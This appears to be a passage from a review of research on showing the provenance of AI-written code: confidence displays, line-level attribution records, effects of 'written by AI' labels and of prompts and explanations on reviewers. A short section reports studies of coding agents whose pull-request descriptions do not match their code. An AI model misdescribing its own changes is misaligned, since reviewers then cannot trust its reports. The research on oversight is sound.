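| 80% (too high) | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Showing confidence ten points too high or too low removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident display realised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident display realised that it was underconfident. Neither group's trust in the AI differed significantly from that of people with the accurate display, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

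In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate, and gave them feedback during ten practice questions. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated display now recognised the problem. With the overconfident display, over-reliance fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but under-reliance rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. Participants had become suspicious of the AI's answers as well as its confidence values, even though the answers were as good as before.

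Developers can check an AI edit by reading or running the code, while people recognising a city have little way to check their answer, so the effects on AI edits may be smaller. But the confidence displays in the city task had only small errors, and the raw confidence values in the JetBrains logs were off by about 30 points on average as predictions of acceptance. Toolmakers who know their confidence values are too high should correct or omit them rather than add a warning, which may just make developers reject more correct edits.

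## Recording where an edit came from

A provenance display can show only what a tool or a person recorded at the time. The most detailed records come from tools that log each edit as an agent makes it. But these tools miss code added any other way, and an ordinary merge can break the link between a record and the code it describes.

### What a record can hold

| What to record | Entry for the postage function | Main difficulty |
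|---|---|---|
| Type of author | AI, human or both | Much code ends up as both |
| Model and version | The model that wrote the ten lines | One session can use several models |
| Prompt | The request for a postage function | The request may be spread over many messages |
| Session | The agent's log, with its commands and test runs | Logs are long and may contain passwords |
| Files the agent read | The page with the shop's postage rules | Opening a file doesn't prove that it influenced the code |
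| Later human changes | `>` changed to `>=` on line 8 | The tool has to tell a fix from reformatting |
| Outside code it resembles | A similar function in a public project | Similarity doesn't prove copying |

Prompts are hard to record because many agents have separate modes for planning and writing code, and the message that triggers an edit may be only "go ahead". *Tracybot* (Khval, Albu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that links code to prompts and stores the planning messages together with the one that produced the code.

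A session log usually shows which files an agent opened. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record for computational notebooks that keeps the prompt, the response and the user's feedback, along with the code, output and errors behind each request.

A model's output doesn't come with a list of the training texts that influenced it, so the only way to find resemblances to outside code is to search published code for similar passages. Some tools do this automatically. GitHub Copilot's code referencing feature compares suggestions with public code on GitHub and logs any match when a developer accepts a completion.

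### Where to keep the record

The simplest place to record an edit's origin is a *trailer*, a labelled line at the end of a commit message, such as `Co-authored-by: Copilot`. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes a longer set of trailers, including `AI-Tool`, `AI-Model`, `AI-Prompt-1` and `AI-Role`. These lines can also go in a *Git note*, which attaches information to a commit without changing it.

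*Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) recommends configuring Git to name Claude Code as both author and committer. The agent's commits then stand out in the project's history, but these fields no longer show who asked for the work.

These options differ most when a team *squashes* a branch, combining all its commits into one new commit:

| Place | Detail | Who writes it | After a squash |
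|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Whole commit | The tool or the developer | May be missing from the new message |
| Author field | Whole commit | The tool, if someone sets it up | The new commit has a single author, often a person |
| Pull-request description | Whole pull request | The tool or the developer | Stays on the hosting site, outside the code's history |
| Git note or trace file | Ranges of lines | The tool | Needs a tool to rewrite it for the new commit |
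| Editor log | Each edit, with its time | An editor extension | Unaffected, but often on one person's computer |

Many reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues wanted a summary of which parts were AI-written and which were human-edited. Only the records in the last two rows are detailed enough to generate that summary automatically. A record kept in any of the five places could still be false.

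### What coding tools record by default

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends its commit messages with a co-author trailer that names the model, such as Claude Opus 5.5. It also adds a line to pull-request descriptions, and developers can turn both off. GitHub's Copilot agent provides more detail through the session links described earlier.

OpenAI's Codex has a setting for the text of the commit trailer, and an empty value removes the trailer. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) shows a team using one profile that adds the trailer in automated work and another that omits it during exploration. Two commits from the same agent can therefore differ in whether they have the trailer only because someone chose a different profile.

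Microsoft once turned on a Copilot commit trailer by default for everyone using VS Code. According to heise online's *WTF*, even an inline completion added the trailer, and some users who deleted the line by hand found it had returned after publishing. It's FOSS reports that the trailer also appeared on commits where nobody had used Copilot. The developer who approved the change apologised, and a fix corrected the detection and turned the trailer off by default again.

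### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for line-level records, written so that tools from different companies can read each other's data. Cursor makes an AI code editor and published the draft in January 2026 for comment. A record for the postage function, in simplified layout and with invented values, would look like this:

```
version      0.1.0
id           (a unique identifier)
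timestamp    2026-12-01T10:00:00Z
vcs          git, revision a1b2c3d
tool         name and version of the coding tool
files
  path       shop/postage.py
  conversations
    url          (link to the conversation)
    contributor  type: ai, model_id: provider/model-name
    ranges       start_line 1, end_line 10, content_hash 7c41e09b
    related      (links to the session or the prompt)
metadata     (anything else the toolmaker adds)
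```

The `vcs` field records the version-control system, such as Git, and the exact revision of the project that the line numbers refer to. To look up a line later, a tool uses Git to find which revision last changed it, then finds the record for that revision and file, and the range that contains the line.

The contributor's type is `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. `mixed` covers AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. A range can override the contributor named for the whole conversation, for instance when one agent hands over to another. A tool can use the content hash, a short code computed from the text of the range, to recognise the same text after it moves.

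The only required top-level fields are the version, identifier, timestamp and list of files. A valid record can omit the model, the conversation link and even the revision, without which the line numbers have no fixed meaning. The prompt is available only through a link, so readers can no longer see it if the company hosting the conversation deletes it. There is also no field for files the agent read. The draft's schema allows only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so its own examples, marked 0.1.0, would fail validation.

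Agent Trace doesn't cover legal ownership, the influence of training data, or code quality. It also doesn't specify how to display the records or where to store them. Cursor leaves it to implementers to handle rebases and merges, where line-level records are most likely to break.

One of the draft's examples includes `"confidence": 0.95` in its metadata with no explanation of what the number estimates, so a display should not present it as the chance that the code is right.

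### FlightRecorder

Commits show the state of the code only when somebody makes one. To study what happens in between, Dick, Bliem and colleagues (2026), in *FlightRecorder*, built a VS Code extension for research on GitHub Copilot. When an accepted inline completion or an agent edit appears in Copilot's log, the extension saves the time, the affected files and a snapshot of the code. Edits in quick succession share a snapshot. The extension also exports the chat and the raw log, and it can colour each character by the edit that introduced it.

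Reading Copilot's own log is better than guessing. CodeWatcher, an earlier tool that Dick and colleagues discuss, has no access to the assistant and infers AI edits from signs such as the size of an insertion. It could mislabel a large paste from the developer's own files as an AI edit.

FlightRecorder's record is also incomplete. It captures an agent's edit before the developer has reviewed it, so a rejection shows up only as a difference in a later snapshot. It doesn't record rejected inline suggestions at all. Human edits don't trigger snapshots, so a fix the developer makes between two agent edits first appears in the second agent snapshot, where it can be mistaken for the agent's work. Dick and colleagues plan to record human edits separately.

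Dick and colleagues tried the extension with 18 computer science students, who spent an hour on a small Python project. Eight worked alone and ten in pairs, for a total of 13 sessions. The extension lost some or all of the data in three sessions, even after a pilot study had exposed earlier faults. Two gave no usable data, one because the student used the command-line version of Copilot and the other because of a Git configuration problem. The third had a gap in its record because the agent changed files through the command line for half an hour instead of using the editor's edit tool. Dick and colleagues call the extension reliable, but they don't report how often it credits code to the wrong source.

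### Ten lines, one fix and a squash

Suppose an agent writes the ten-line postage function and commits it. A colleague changes `>` to `>=` on line 8. A formatter, a program that tidies code layout, then adjusts the spacing on all ten lines. Finally, the colleague squashes the branch into one commit.

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records which lines of code an AI agent wrote. OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 (Four Signals, *Same mission, bigger stage*, 2026). After each edit or command, the agent triggers a checkpoint that marks the new lines as AI-written. The extension treats changes made between agent runs as human-written. When someone commits, it turns the checkpoints into a Git note that lists which lines came from which session. A squash creates a new commit without that note, so the extension has to write another one.

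Going by each method's documentation, this is what it should report after the squash:

| Method | The nine other lines | Line 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Git's blame command | The author of the squashed commit | The same |
| Trailer, if someone kept it | AI helped with the commit | The same |
| Trailer, if it was lost | Nothing about AI | The same |
| Pull-request description | AI helped with the pull request | The same |
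| Agent Trace, if no tool wrote a new record | No record | No record |
| Git AI, squashed on the colleague's computer | The agent's session | The colleague |
| Git AI, squashed on GitHub without extra set-up | No data | No data |
| Tracybot, squashed on the colleague's computer | The agent's prompt | The agent's prompt or the colleague |
| FlightRecorder | An agent edit | An agent edit, still with `>` |

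Agent Trace's content hash doesn't help here, because one hash covers all ten lines and adding a single character changes it. The formatter would probably have changed it anyway.

Tracybot takes hidden snapshots of the code before and after each agent edit. To avoid crediting formatters with AI code, it ignores changes when the old and new text are more similar than a set threshold. Whether it ignores the fix to line 8 depends on that threshold. The fix adds one character but changes what some customers pay, and a similarity score can understate the importance of such a change. In a survey of 24 people, mostly students, Khval and colleagues found that more than 83% agreed with the tool's attribution in every scenario but one. The exception led the researchers to conclude that a fixed threshold is not a reliable way to decide which changes matter.

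Git AI gives the most useful answer when the squash happens locally, but it still credits line 8 to the colleague, although the agent wrote nearly all of it. Participants in a focus group on Tracybot found a choice between "human" and "AI" too simple, and wanted to see how code had changed over time. whogitit, a tool from dotsetlabs, has a separate class for AI lines that a person modified, which would suit line 8 but wouldn't show that the original had a boundary error.

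### Missing and false records

A developer who copies the postage function from a chat window into the editor bypasses all of this logging. These tools label a line "human" whenever no connected agent reported it, so Git AI would treat the pasted lines as human. Khval and colleagues explicitly leave such code outside Tracybot's scope.

Software that detects AI code by its style might fill part of the gap. Khval and colleagues cite a classifier by Bisztray and colleagues that identified, with up to 97.56% accuracy, which model had written a program. But those programs were entirely AI-written, and detection works less well once a person has edited the code.

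Records also go missing when a coding tool changes. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, Copilot's command-line tool, Codex and Cursor each altered or added edit tools, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. Other entries describe records that were lost or wrong because of squash merges, pull requests from copies of a project, or heavy load. Renaming a file with Git's own command still loses the record, although the documentation promises that attribution "is never lost".

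A display should mark lines whose origin was not recorded. Git AI does this in its comparison view, which labels each changed line with an AI tool, a person's name or "no-data". If a display used only an AI badge, unrecorded lines would look like human work.

Missing records make it hard to estimate how much code AI writes. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) measured a share of 14.5% from AI trailers but treats it as a minimum. An attempt to estimate the share without trailers failed. Even the minimum assumes that every trailer is true, and the VS Code episode shows that trailers can be false.

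The tool *agentdiff* digitally signs its line-level records, which is presented as "proof" in contrast to the guesswork of detection. A signature can show that nobody altered a record after it was signed, but the record may still credit a line to the wrong author.

People also have reasons to avoid leaving a record. Some participants in the Tracybot study feared that managers would use it to micromanage them or monitor their performance, which could discourage developers from being open about using AI. Storing full sessions adds a privacy risk. During development, Khval and colleagues found that their tool could capture sensitive files that were excluded from Git. Git AI keeps sessions outside Git and removes sensitive content before storing them.

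Disclosure rules can cover pasted code because they apply to people as well as tools. A project could ask contributors to fill in Spinellis's headers however the code was added, though it would have to trust their answers. A rule can also distinguish who wrote the code from who is responsible for it. When Jarmak takes over another contributor's pull request, the original commits keep their author, and Jarmak credits that person in the new request and takes responsibility for the merge.

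Jarmak advises every project to test whether its chosen format survives the team's actual workflow, including squashes, file moves, copied patches and edits that a developer accepts only in part. The postage example would make a good first test, because if the record shows the wrong author for line 8, or none, the display will too.

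## What a label saying "written by AI" changes

Developers look at code for longer when a label says AI wrote it, but there is little evidence that they catch more errors. In one small experiment, people who knew that AI had written the faulty code they were given fixed more of its bugs. In a much larger experiment, a label had no detectable effect on whether reviewers accepted wrong changes. A label can also lower reviewers' opinion of the developer who used the AI, though apparently not if the reviewers use AI themselves.

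These findings come from experiments that keep the code the same and vary what people learn about its origin. Records of ordinary work can't isolate the effect of a label, because AI code and human code also differ in content.

### Repairing bugs

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects to repair: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. The projects contained 12 bugs. Copilot had written the faulty parts, using prompts the researchers had chosen to lead it into typical mistakes. Participants had 20 minutes per project and could run the code and use Copilot themselves. Beforehand, the researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin.

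| | Told that AI wrote the code | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
| Time with the eyes resting on text, in seconds | 254 | 207 | 0.050 |
| Searches and jumps through the code | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

On average, people in the informed group repaired about 1.6 more of the 12 bugs. The group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. This is the most direct evidence that knowing about AI authorship helps people fix errors, but the estimate is imprecise. The p-value of 0.042 corresponds to a 95% interval from just above zero to about 26 percentage points.

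The changes in behaviour are less certain. Tang and colleagues compared the groups on more than 20 measures of behaviour, gaze and workload, and treated p-values below 0.10 as partial support. With that many comparisons, about two would fall below 0.10 by chance even if the information had no effect. The p-values for the extra searching and the extra use of Copilot are both between 0.05 and 0.10.

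Knowing the source may have helped people make sense of strange code. Of the 14 participants in the uninformed group, 11 had not realised that AI wrote the code. Yet Copilot made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It hard-coded the example answers into the path-finding program, and it gave a lion feathers. One participant at first thought the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the path-finding code had some special meaning. A reader who knows that AI wrote such code can discard it sooner, instead of looking for the reason a colleague might have had for writing it.

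That advantage depends on the mistakes being odd. The `>` in line 8 of the postage function isn't odd, since a person or a model could make that mistake. The experiment also used an early version of Copilot, and newer models probably make fewer odd mistakes.

Every piece of AI code that participants had to repair contained at least one bug, so suspicion was always justified. The experiment therefore can't show whether developers who are told that AI wrote the code would also rewrite code that was fine. Some participants deleted whole blocks and started again, which makes sense when code is beyond repair but is wasteful when it already works.

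Participants learned about the AI once, at the start of a two-hour session, whereas a developer sees a badge dozens of times a day and may stop noticing it. Participants also disagreed about how knowing about the AI would affect their workload. One expected to be more careful throughout, while another expected to save effort by skipping the repetitive parts and checking only the logic.

### Looking for longer

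In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed code. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, which came from versions of two popular open-source projects from before October 2021, and the researchers added some faults. In two of the files, each participant saw one or two passages with a label in the code editor saying they were AI-generated, while other participants saw the same passages without the label.

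The eye tracker recorded *fixations*, when the eye rests on one spot (here for more than 200 milliseconds), and *saccades*, the jumps from one fixation to the next. Total fixation time shows how long someone looked at a passage. Short saccades suggest reading line by line, and long ones suggest skimming.

| | Effect of the label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | about 39% longer | 9% to 75% longer |
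| Length of eye jumps | about 1% longer | 7% shorter to 11% longer |

(The study gives these effects on a logarithmic scale, as 0.33 and 0.01, and the percentages are approximate conversions.)

The paper's most striking figure, a 60% increase, comes from a single 25-line passage, which reviewers looked at for about 15 seconds longer when it was labeled. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and made no real difference on very short or simple passages. The estimates for individual passages are rough because people read at very different speeds.

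Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. The claim about thoroughness goes too far, because the eye jumps are evidence against a switch from skimming to close reading but not against more thinking. A reviewer who reads a function line by line twice doubles the fixation time but leaves the average jump unchanged. Stopping at `total > 50` to work out what happens to an order of exactly 50 also adds fixation time without changing the average jump.

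The study also cannot show that the extra time was useful, because the researchers deliberately did not assess which faults people found. They told participants this in advance. A reviewer might have used the extra 15 seconds to find a fault, to confirm that there was none, or to wonder what the AI had been asked to do.

Some of the extra time may also come from the rest of the label. The label was a highlighted block with the name of a fictional tool, the time and the prompt. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they had used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to compare them. A badge saying only "Written by AI" gives reviewers nothing to compare with the code, so it might hold their attention for less time.

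Most participants (20 of 32) said that they reviewed labelled code in the same way as any other code. The other 12 looked for different things, depending on what they expected AI to get wrong. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The error in the postage function was in its logic, so reviewers who concentrated on style would have been checking the wrong thing. One game developer said that odd complexity in a person's code probably has a reason, but in AI code it looks suspicious. The same effect may have helped in the Copilot experiment.

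In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) showed reviewers patches written by automatic repair tools and labelled some of them as human work. As Khojah and colleagues summarise the results, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-written. The length of their eye jumps did not differ significantly.

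Turning to the tests helps if they cover the fault. Tests on orders of 20 and 80 would not cover it, and the reviewer would have spent less time on line 8.

### Accepting or rejecting a change

Longer reviews keep errors out of a program only if they change decisions. In the largest experiment on decisions, *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is a fix suggested in reply to a reviewer's comment. On sites such as GitHub, a developer can accept such a fix with one click. A label named either a human or an AI as the revision's source, and the surrounding code was either simple or complex. The analysis accounted for whether the revision was correct.

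Reviewers accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on over-reliance, under-reliance or correct decisions. There was also no statistical support for the idea that the label changed the effect of complexity.

In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, the label added the most time on complex code, which is also where people in the experiment by Singh and colleagues accepted more wrong revisions. If the extra time helped reviewers find faults, an AI label should have reduced over-reliance most on complex code, but Singh and colleagues found no clear sign of that. This is only indirect evidence that the extra time achieves little, because the two studies used different labels and tasks.

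The lack of a detectable effect also does not rule out a modest one. If half of the 385 participants saw a wrong revision, and half of those saw the AI label, each group would have about 96 people. The estimated difference in over-reliance could then be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The study could easily miss the effect of a label that prevented one in ten acceptances of wrong code.

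Zhong and colleagues found that developers in real projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made during reviews, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Most of this gap probably has causes other than prejudice against AI. An effect that large would be much harder to miss than a small one, and the experiment gives no sign that the name on a suggestion makes a difference of anything like 40 points. The suggestions themselves also differ, and those that developers adopted from agents went with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code.

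In surveys, many reviewers say they trust AI pull requests less and hold them to a stricter standard, but they can believe this and still make the same decision about a particular change with or without the label. Rahman and colleagues, who ran one such survey, point out that a label experiment is narrower because it isolates the response to one piece of information in one task.

An older study, *Biases and Differences in Code Review Using Medical Imaging and Eyetracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), did find an effect on decisions. It recorded software engineers' brain activity and eye movements while they reviewed patches. The engineers rejected patches labeled as machine-written more often than patches labeled as human-written. They also acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as strong as their bias on gender, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority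 but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). The 2020 study predates AI coding assistants based on language models, and its "machine" was a bot that wrote patches with no human involved.

A label that makes developers warier of every edit also leads them to reject correct ones, so more rejections do not mean better review. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues argue that a team that always demands extra checks on AI contributions, whatever evidence comes with them, may waste effort and hold back work that someone has already checked properly.

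### Opinions of the author

Most AI edits reach a reviewer under a person's name, so a label also gives the reviewer information about that person. Gai, Hou and Tu (2025), in *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology*, tested how 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company interpret this information. Each engineer read the same Python code and a statement that a colleague had written it either with or without AI help.

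*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that reviewers rated the engineer's competence on an 11-point scale at an average of 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it. Their ratings of the work itself were 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, a difference well within chance. We can therefore infer little from the lower competence ratings about whether reviewers would have accepted the change.

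Women's ratings fell by 0.83 points, about twice the 0.41-point penalty for men. The penalty was also more severe for older workers, according to a summary of the research, *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025).

Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted the company's AI coding tool. They lowered their competence ratings by 0.90 points, while the ratings from those who had adopted it did not change significantly. Men who had not adopted the tool were the harshest, rating women 1.79 points lower for using AI.

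Butler and colleagues looked for the same penalty at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code at least occasionally. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. A sentence in the commit message said either that AI had helped to generate the code or that no AI was used. Reviewers also saw the author's title, either Level 1 Engineer (junior) or Principal Engineer (senior). The researchers paired titles, sentences and code at random.

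| What reviewers judged | Effect of disclosing AI use | Effect of a senior title |
|---|---|---|
| Author's competence | −0.03 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06) | +0.18 |
| Quality, readability and security of the code | None detected | +0.15 |
| Whether to recommend hiring the author | None detected | None detected |
| Number of comments on the code | None detected | None detected |

The numbers are roughly in standard deviations. On the same scale, the penalty that Gai, Hou and Tu found would be about −0.28, far outside the interval. A much smaller penalty is still possible.

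Reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior author, and they rated that author as less skilled. Senior reviewers did this no more than junior ones. A full provenance record often names the person who set the AI's task, so a display that puts that person's name and job title next to the edit may change how reviewers see the code, even if the words "written by AI" do not.

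The researchers planted bugs in three of the four pieces of code, but they measured ratings and the number of comments, not how many of the bugs reviewers found. A reviewer could leave the same number of comments on two versions of the code and catch the bug in only one.

Outside software, the penalty for disclosing AI use seems more persistent. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on work ranging from analytics to creative writing. As Butler and colleagues summarise them, people trusted others less for disclosing AI use, even when the AI had only proofread the work. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people with a favourable view of technology. These experiments measured trust in a person, which may have little to do with how carefully someone would check that person's code.

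### Why the results differ

| Experiment | How people learned about the AI | What the comparison group learned | Effect of the information about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | An announcement before the session | Nothing | More bugs repaired |
| Khojah and colleagues | A highlighted block in the code, with the prompt | No label on that passage | Longer looks, similar eye jumps |
| Singh and colleagues | A label on the revision | A label naming a human | None detected on decisions |
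| Huang, Leach and colleagues | A label naming a machine | A label naming a human | More rejections |
| Gai, Hou and Tu | A statement that the engineer used AI | A statement that the engineer did not | Lower competence ratings, similar ratings of the work |
| Butler and colleagues | A sentence in the commit message | A sentence saying that no AI was used | None detected on ratings |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different outcomes. A reviewer can look at a passage for longer, think less of its author and still make the same decision. The results on errors are harder to reconcile. Informed participants repaired more bugs in one experiment, but in another, labels made no detectable difference to whether participants accepted wrong revisions.

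Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. In the Java projects, people spent up to an hour tracing, running and rewriting code that was always faulty, and knowing where it came from could help them interpret it. A reviewer deciding on one suggested revision has less to interpret and fewer ways to act on a suspicion. But the Java result came from 28 people and barely reached statistical significance, so it could also be due to chance. Until someone repeats the Java study with more people and both correct and faulty code, the decision experiment deserves more weight as a guide to reviewing.

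Familiarity with AI is the most likely reason the studies differ on whether people think less of an author who used AI. At the Chinese company, only 41% of engineers had tried the in-house tool even once after a year, and those who had adopted it didn't penalize authors for using AI. Nearly everyone in the Microsoft study used AI, and they didn't penalize authors either. This doesn't prove that using AI removes the prejudice, because engineers at the Chinese company chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who look down on AI work may have avoided it.

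The wording of the label probably matters too, but it is hard to say how. The sentence used at Microsoft said that AI "was used to assist with code generation", which leaves a person responsible for the result. The patches in the brain-scanning study came from a bot working alone, and reviewers rejected more of them. Yet Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use lost more trust than an AI agent that did the same task by itself. A badge reading "Written by AI" is closer to describing a bot working alone than a person using AI, so the reassuring result from Microsoft may not apply to it. The Microsoft sentence also differed from the standard co-author line that coding agents now add to commits.

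Some reviewers may not have noticed the label. Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had seen the sentence about AI. When people left written feedback, they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews where the commit message disclosed it and in 7 of 236 where the message said there was none, so at least some had read it. The author's title was more prominent because it appeared with the name and photo in a header that stayed in view as people scrolled. This difference in prominence could account for some of the difference between the effects of seniority and AI use. In Khojah and colleagues' study, the label that drew longer looks was a coloured block around the code itself.

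In the Java experiment, most participants who were told nothing about AI didn't think of it, so the announcement gave the other participants new information. Developers today may already assume that AI helped write any code they review. If so, a "written by AI" label tells them little, and a label marking code as human-written could be more informative.

None of these experiments followed a team through weeks of ordinary reviewing, with large changes and a backlog. Jarmak suggests that a team compare similar reviews with and without the label in its own tools, and look at what reviewers do and fix rather than how much code is labeled. The team should also decide beforehand which review decision the label is meant to influence. If nobody can name one, the label may still be worth keeping for tracing faults later, but it has no clear purpose during review.

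### Whether people disclose AI use

A label can also change what developers do before anyone reviews their code. Gai, Hou and Tu asked 919 engineers whether they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Çıtak reports that 61% of those who expected almost no penalty had adopted the AI tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Most expected little penalty, with average scores below 2 on a 7-point scale. Expecting a penalty may discourage adoption, but someone who already dislikes AI may also assume that their manager does.

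The survey measured whether engineers used the tool, not whether they disclosed it, but an engineer who uses AI and fears a penalty has an obvious reason to leave no record. The Microsoft engineers had less to fear, and rated their comfort with disclosing AI use in writing code at 6.17 out of 7. So labels are probably most complete in teams where they carry the least stigma.

Hidden AI use is a problem for review because people draw conclusions from a missing label. Khojah and colleagues told their participants that company rules required a label on all AI code, so unlabelled code appeared to be human work. One test manager, who trusted AI code more than human code, still reviewed the two unlabelled files faster than the two labelled ones. If an engineer had pasted the postage function into one of those unlabelled files without disclosing it, the function would have received the quicker review.

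## Showing the prompt, the reasons and the tests behind an edit

Besides naming an edit's author, a provenance display can show the request behind the edit, earlier attempts, the AI's reasons, the documents it read, and any tests or proofs. This evidence is most useful when it gives the developer something independent of the code to compare it with. Explanations can raise trust in an AI's work even when the work is no better, and it is much less clear that they help people notice errors. Tests are weak evidence if the model wrote them after seeing its own faulty code, because they usually miss the fault.

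### The prompt

Suppose the request for the postage function was "make standard postage free on orders of 50 or more". A reviewer who sees that sentence beside `total > 50` has a good chance of noticing that the code excludes orders of exactly 50. But if the person had typed "free on orders over 50" by mistake, the code would match the prompt and the reviewer would be falsely reassured, because comparing code with a prompt can't reveal a mistake in the prompt itself.

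Developers disagree about whether they want this information. For *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers who use AI tools. One said the history of prompts would show which sections to look at more closely. Another thought the history could be hard for a reviewer to follow, and didn't care how the author had prompted the AI as long as the code worked and looked good. Some reviewers in the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues did use the prompt, but the results don't show whether it helped them find faults.

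### The history of attempts

After those interviews, Exarhakos and colleagues built EvoGraph, a VS Code extension that records the conversation and the code together as a branching graph of checkpoints. The extension adds a checkpoint whenever the developer sends a prompt or applies code the AI proposed, and the developer can add others after editing by hand. Clicking an earlier checkpoint restores both the code and the conversation, and continuing from there starts a new branch without deleting the old one. The developer can also compare two checkpoints or have the AI merge them. A review mode colours AI-written lines blue and human-edited lines green, and hovering over a line shows the checkpoint it came from.

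The history of attempts could expose the postage error if an early attempt had used `>=` and a later rewrite had changed it to `>`, but not if every attempt had used `>`.

Twenty people each spent 25 minutes improving a small web application with EvoGraph and 25 minutes improving another with a similar chat assistant that had no graph or review mode. They rated EvoGraph as less frustrating and said it made it easier to try alternatives, refine prompts and trace where changes came from. Their ratings of how easy it was to review the chat history did not differ significantly between the tools.

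The study did not measure error detection or code quality. Participants made little use of the review mode, the part closest to a provenance display. Exarhakos and colleagues think this was because the tasks were short and the AI had written most of the code. In interviews, participants mostly valued being able to experiment and then return to a version that worked, which is a real benefit but a different one from catching errors.

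The record also had gaps. One participant forgot to create a checkpoint after editing by hand, so their changes got mixed up with the AI's next ones. GPT-4o wrote each checkpoint's title and description, so a developer who skims the graph is reading an AI's account of the changes.

### Stated reasons

Coding agents usually describe their edits. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) argues that these descriptions often cover what the code does but leave out why the solution suits the project and which alternatives the agent considered. For the postage function, "returns 0 when the total is above 50" accurately describes the faulty code. The reason "the shop's rules make postage free above 50" is more useful, because a developer can check it against the rules and find that it is false.

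*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) investigates descriptions that don't match the code. This problem may not be very common, since *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are generally close in meaning to their changes. It suggests automatically flagging pull requests where the similarity is unusually low. Such a flag might catch a description of a feature the agent never built. It would probably miss the mismatch on line 8, because a sentence about free postage on orders of 50 or more is very similar in meaning to `total > 50`.

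Two experiments have tested how explanations affect programmers' decisions about code. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, had 34 people review nine pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o had reviewed each one and recommended accepting or rejecting it. Every participant saw three pull requests with each amount of explanation:

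| What participants saw | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Agreed with the AI | Average time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, reasons, and explanations attached to the code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences in trust scores and agreement rates were between the highest and lowest of each. The differences in time could easily be due to chance.

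The recommendations were equally accurate at all three levels, so better advice doesn't explain the extra trust. The experiment can't show whether the explanations misled anyone, though, because every recommendation matched the project's decision. Reasons raised agreement by 22 percentage points, but they may have helped people reach the right decision or merely been persuasive. Separating the two would require some wrong recommendations, which Gao and colleagues propose for a later study.

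They also suggest that the fullest explanations led people to scrutinise the AI more. Every written answer that questioned the AI's reasoning came from participants looking at those explanations, and one participant noticed that the argument contradicted the recommendation. But the drop in agreement from 89% to 77% was not significant after correction, and disagreeing with the AI here always meant disagreeing with the project's decision. A fault in the random assignment also made some pull requests appear more often with one amount of explanation than another, which may have affected the results.

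The second experiment concerned code comments. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript exercise alone. The programmers then received a ChatGPT solution, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled ChatGPT's.

Programmers adopted more of the code when it had comments (p = 0.027), and expertise made no detectable difference to this effect. The result is not very strong, and the comments may not fully explain it. ChatGPT wrote the versions with and without comments in response to different prompts, so the code itself may also have differed.

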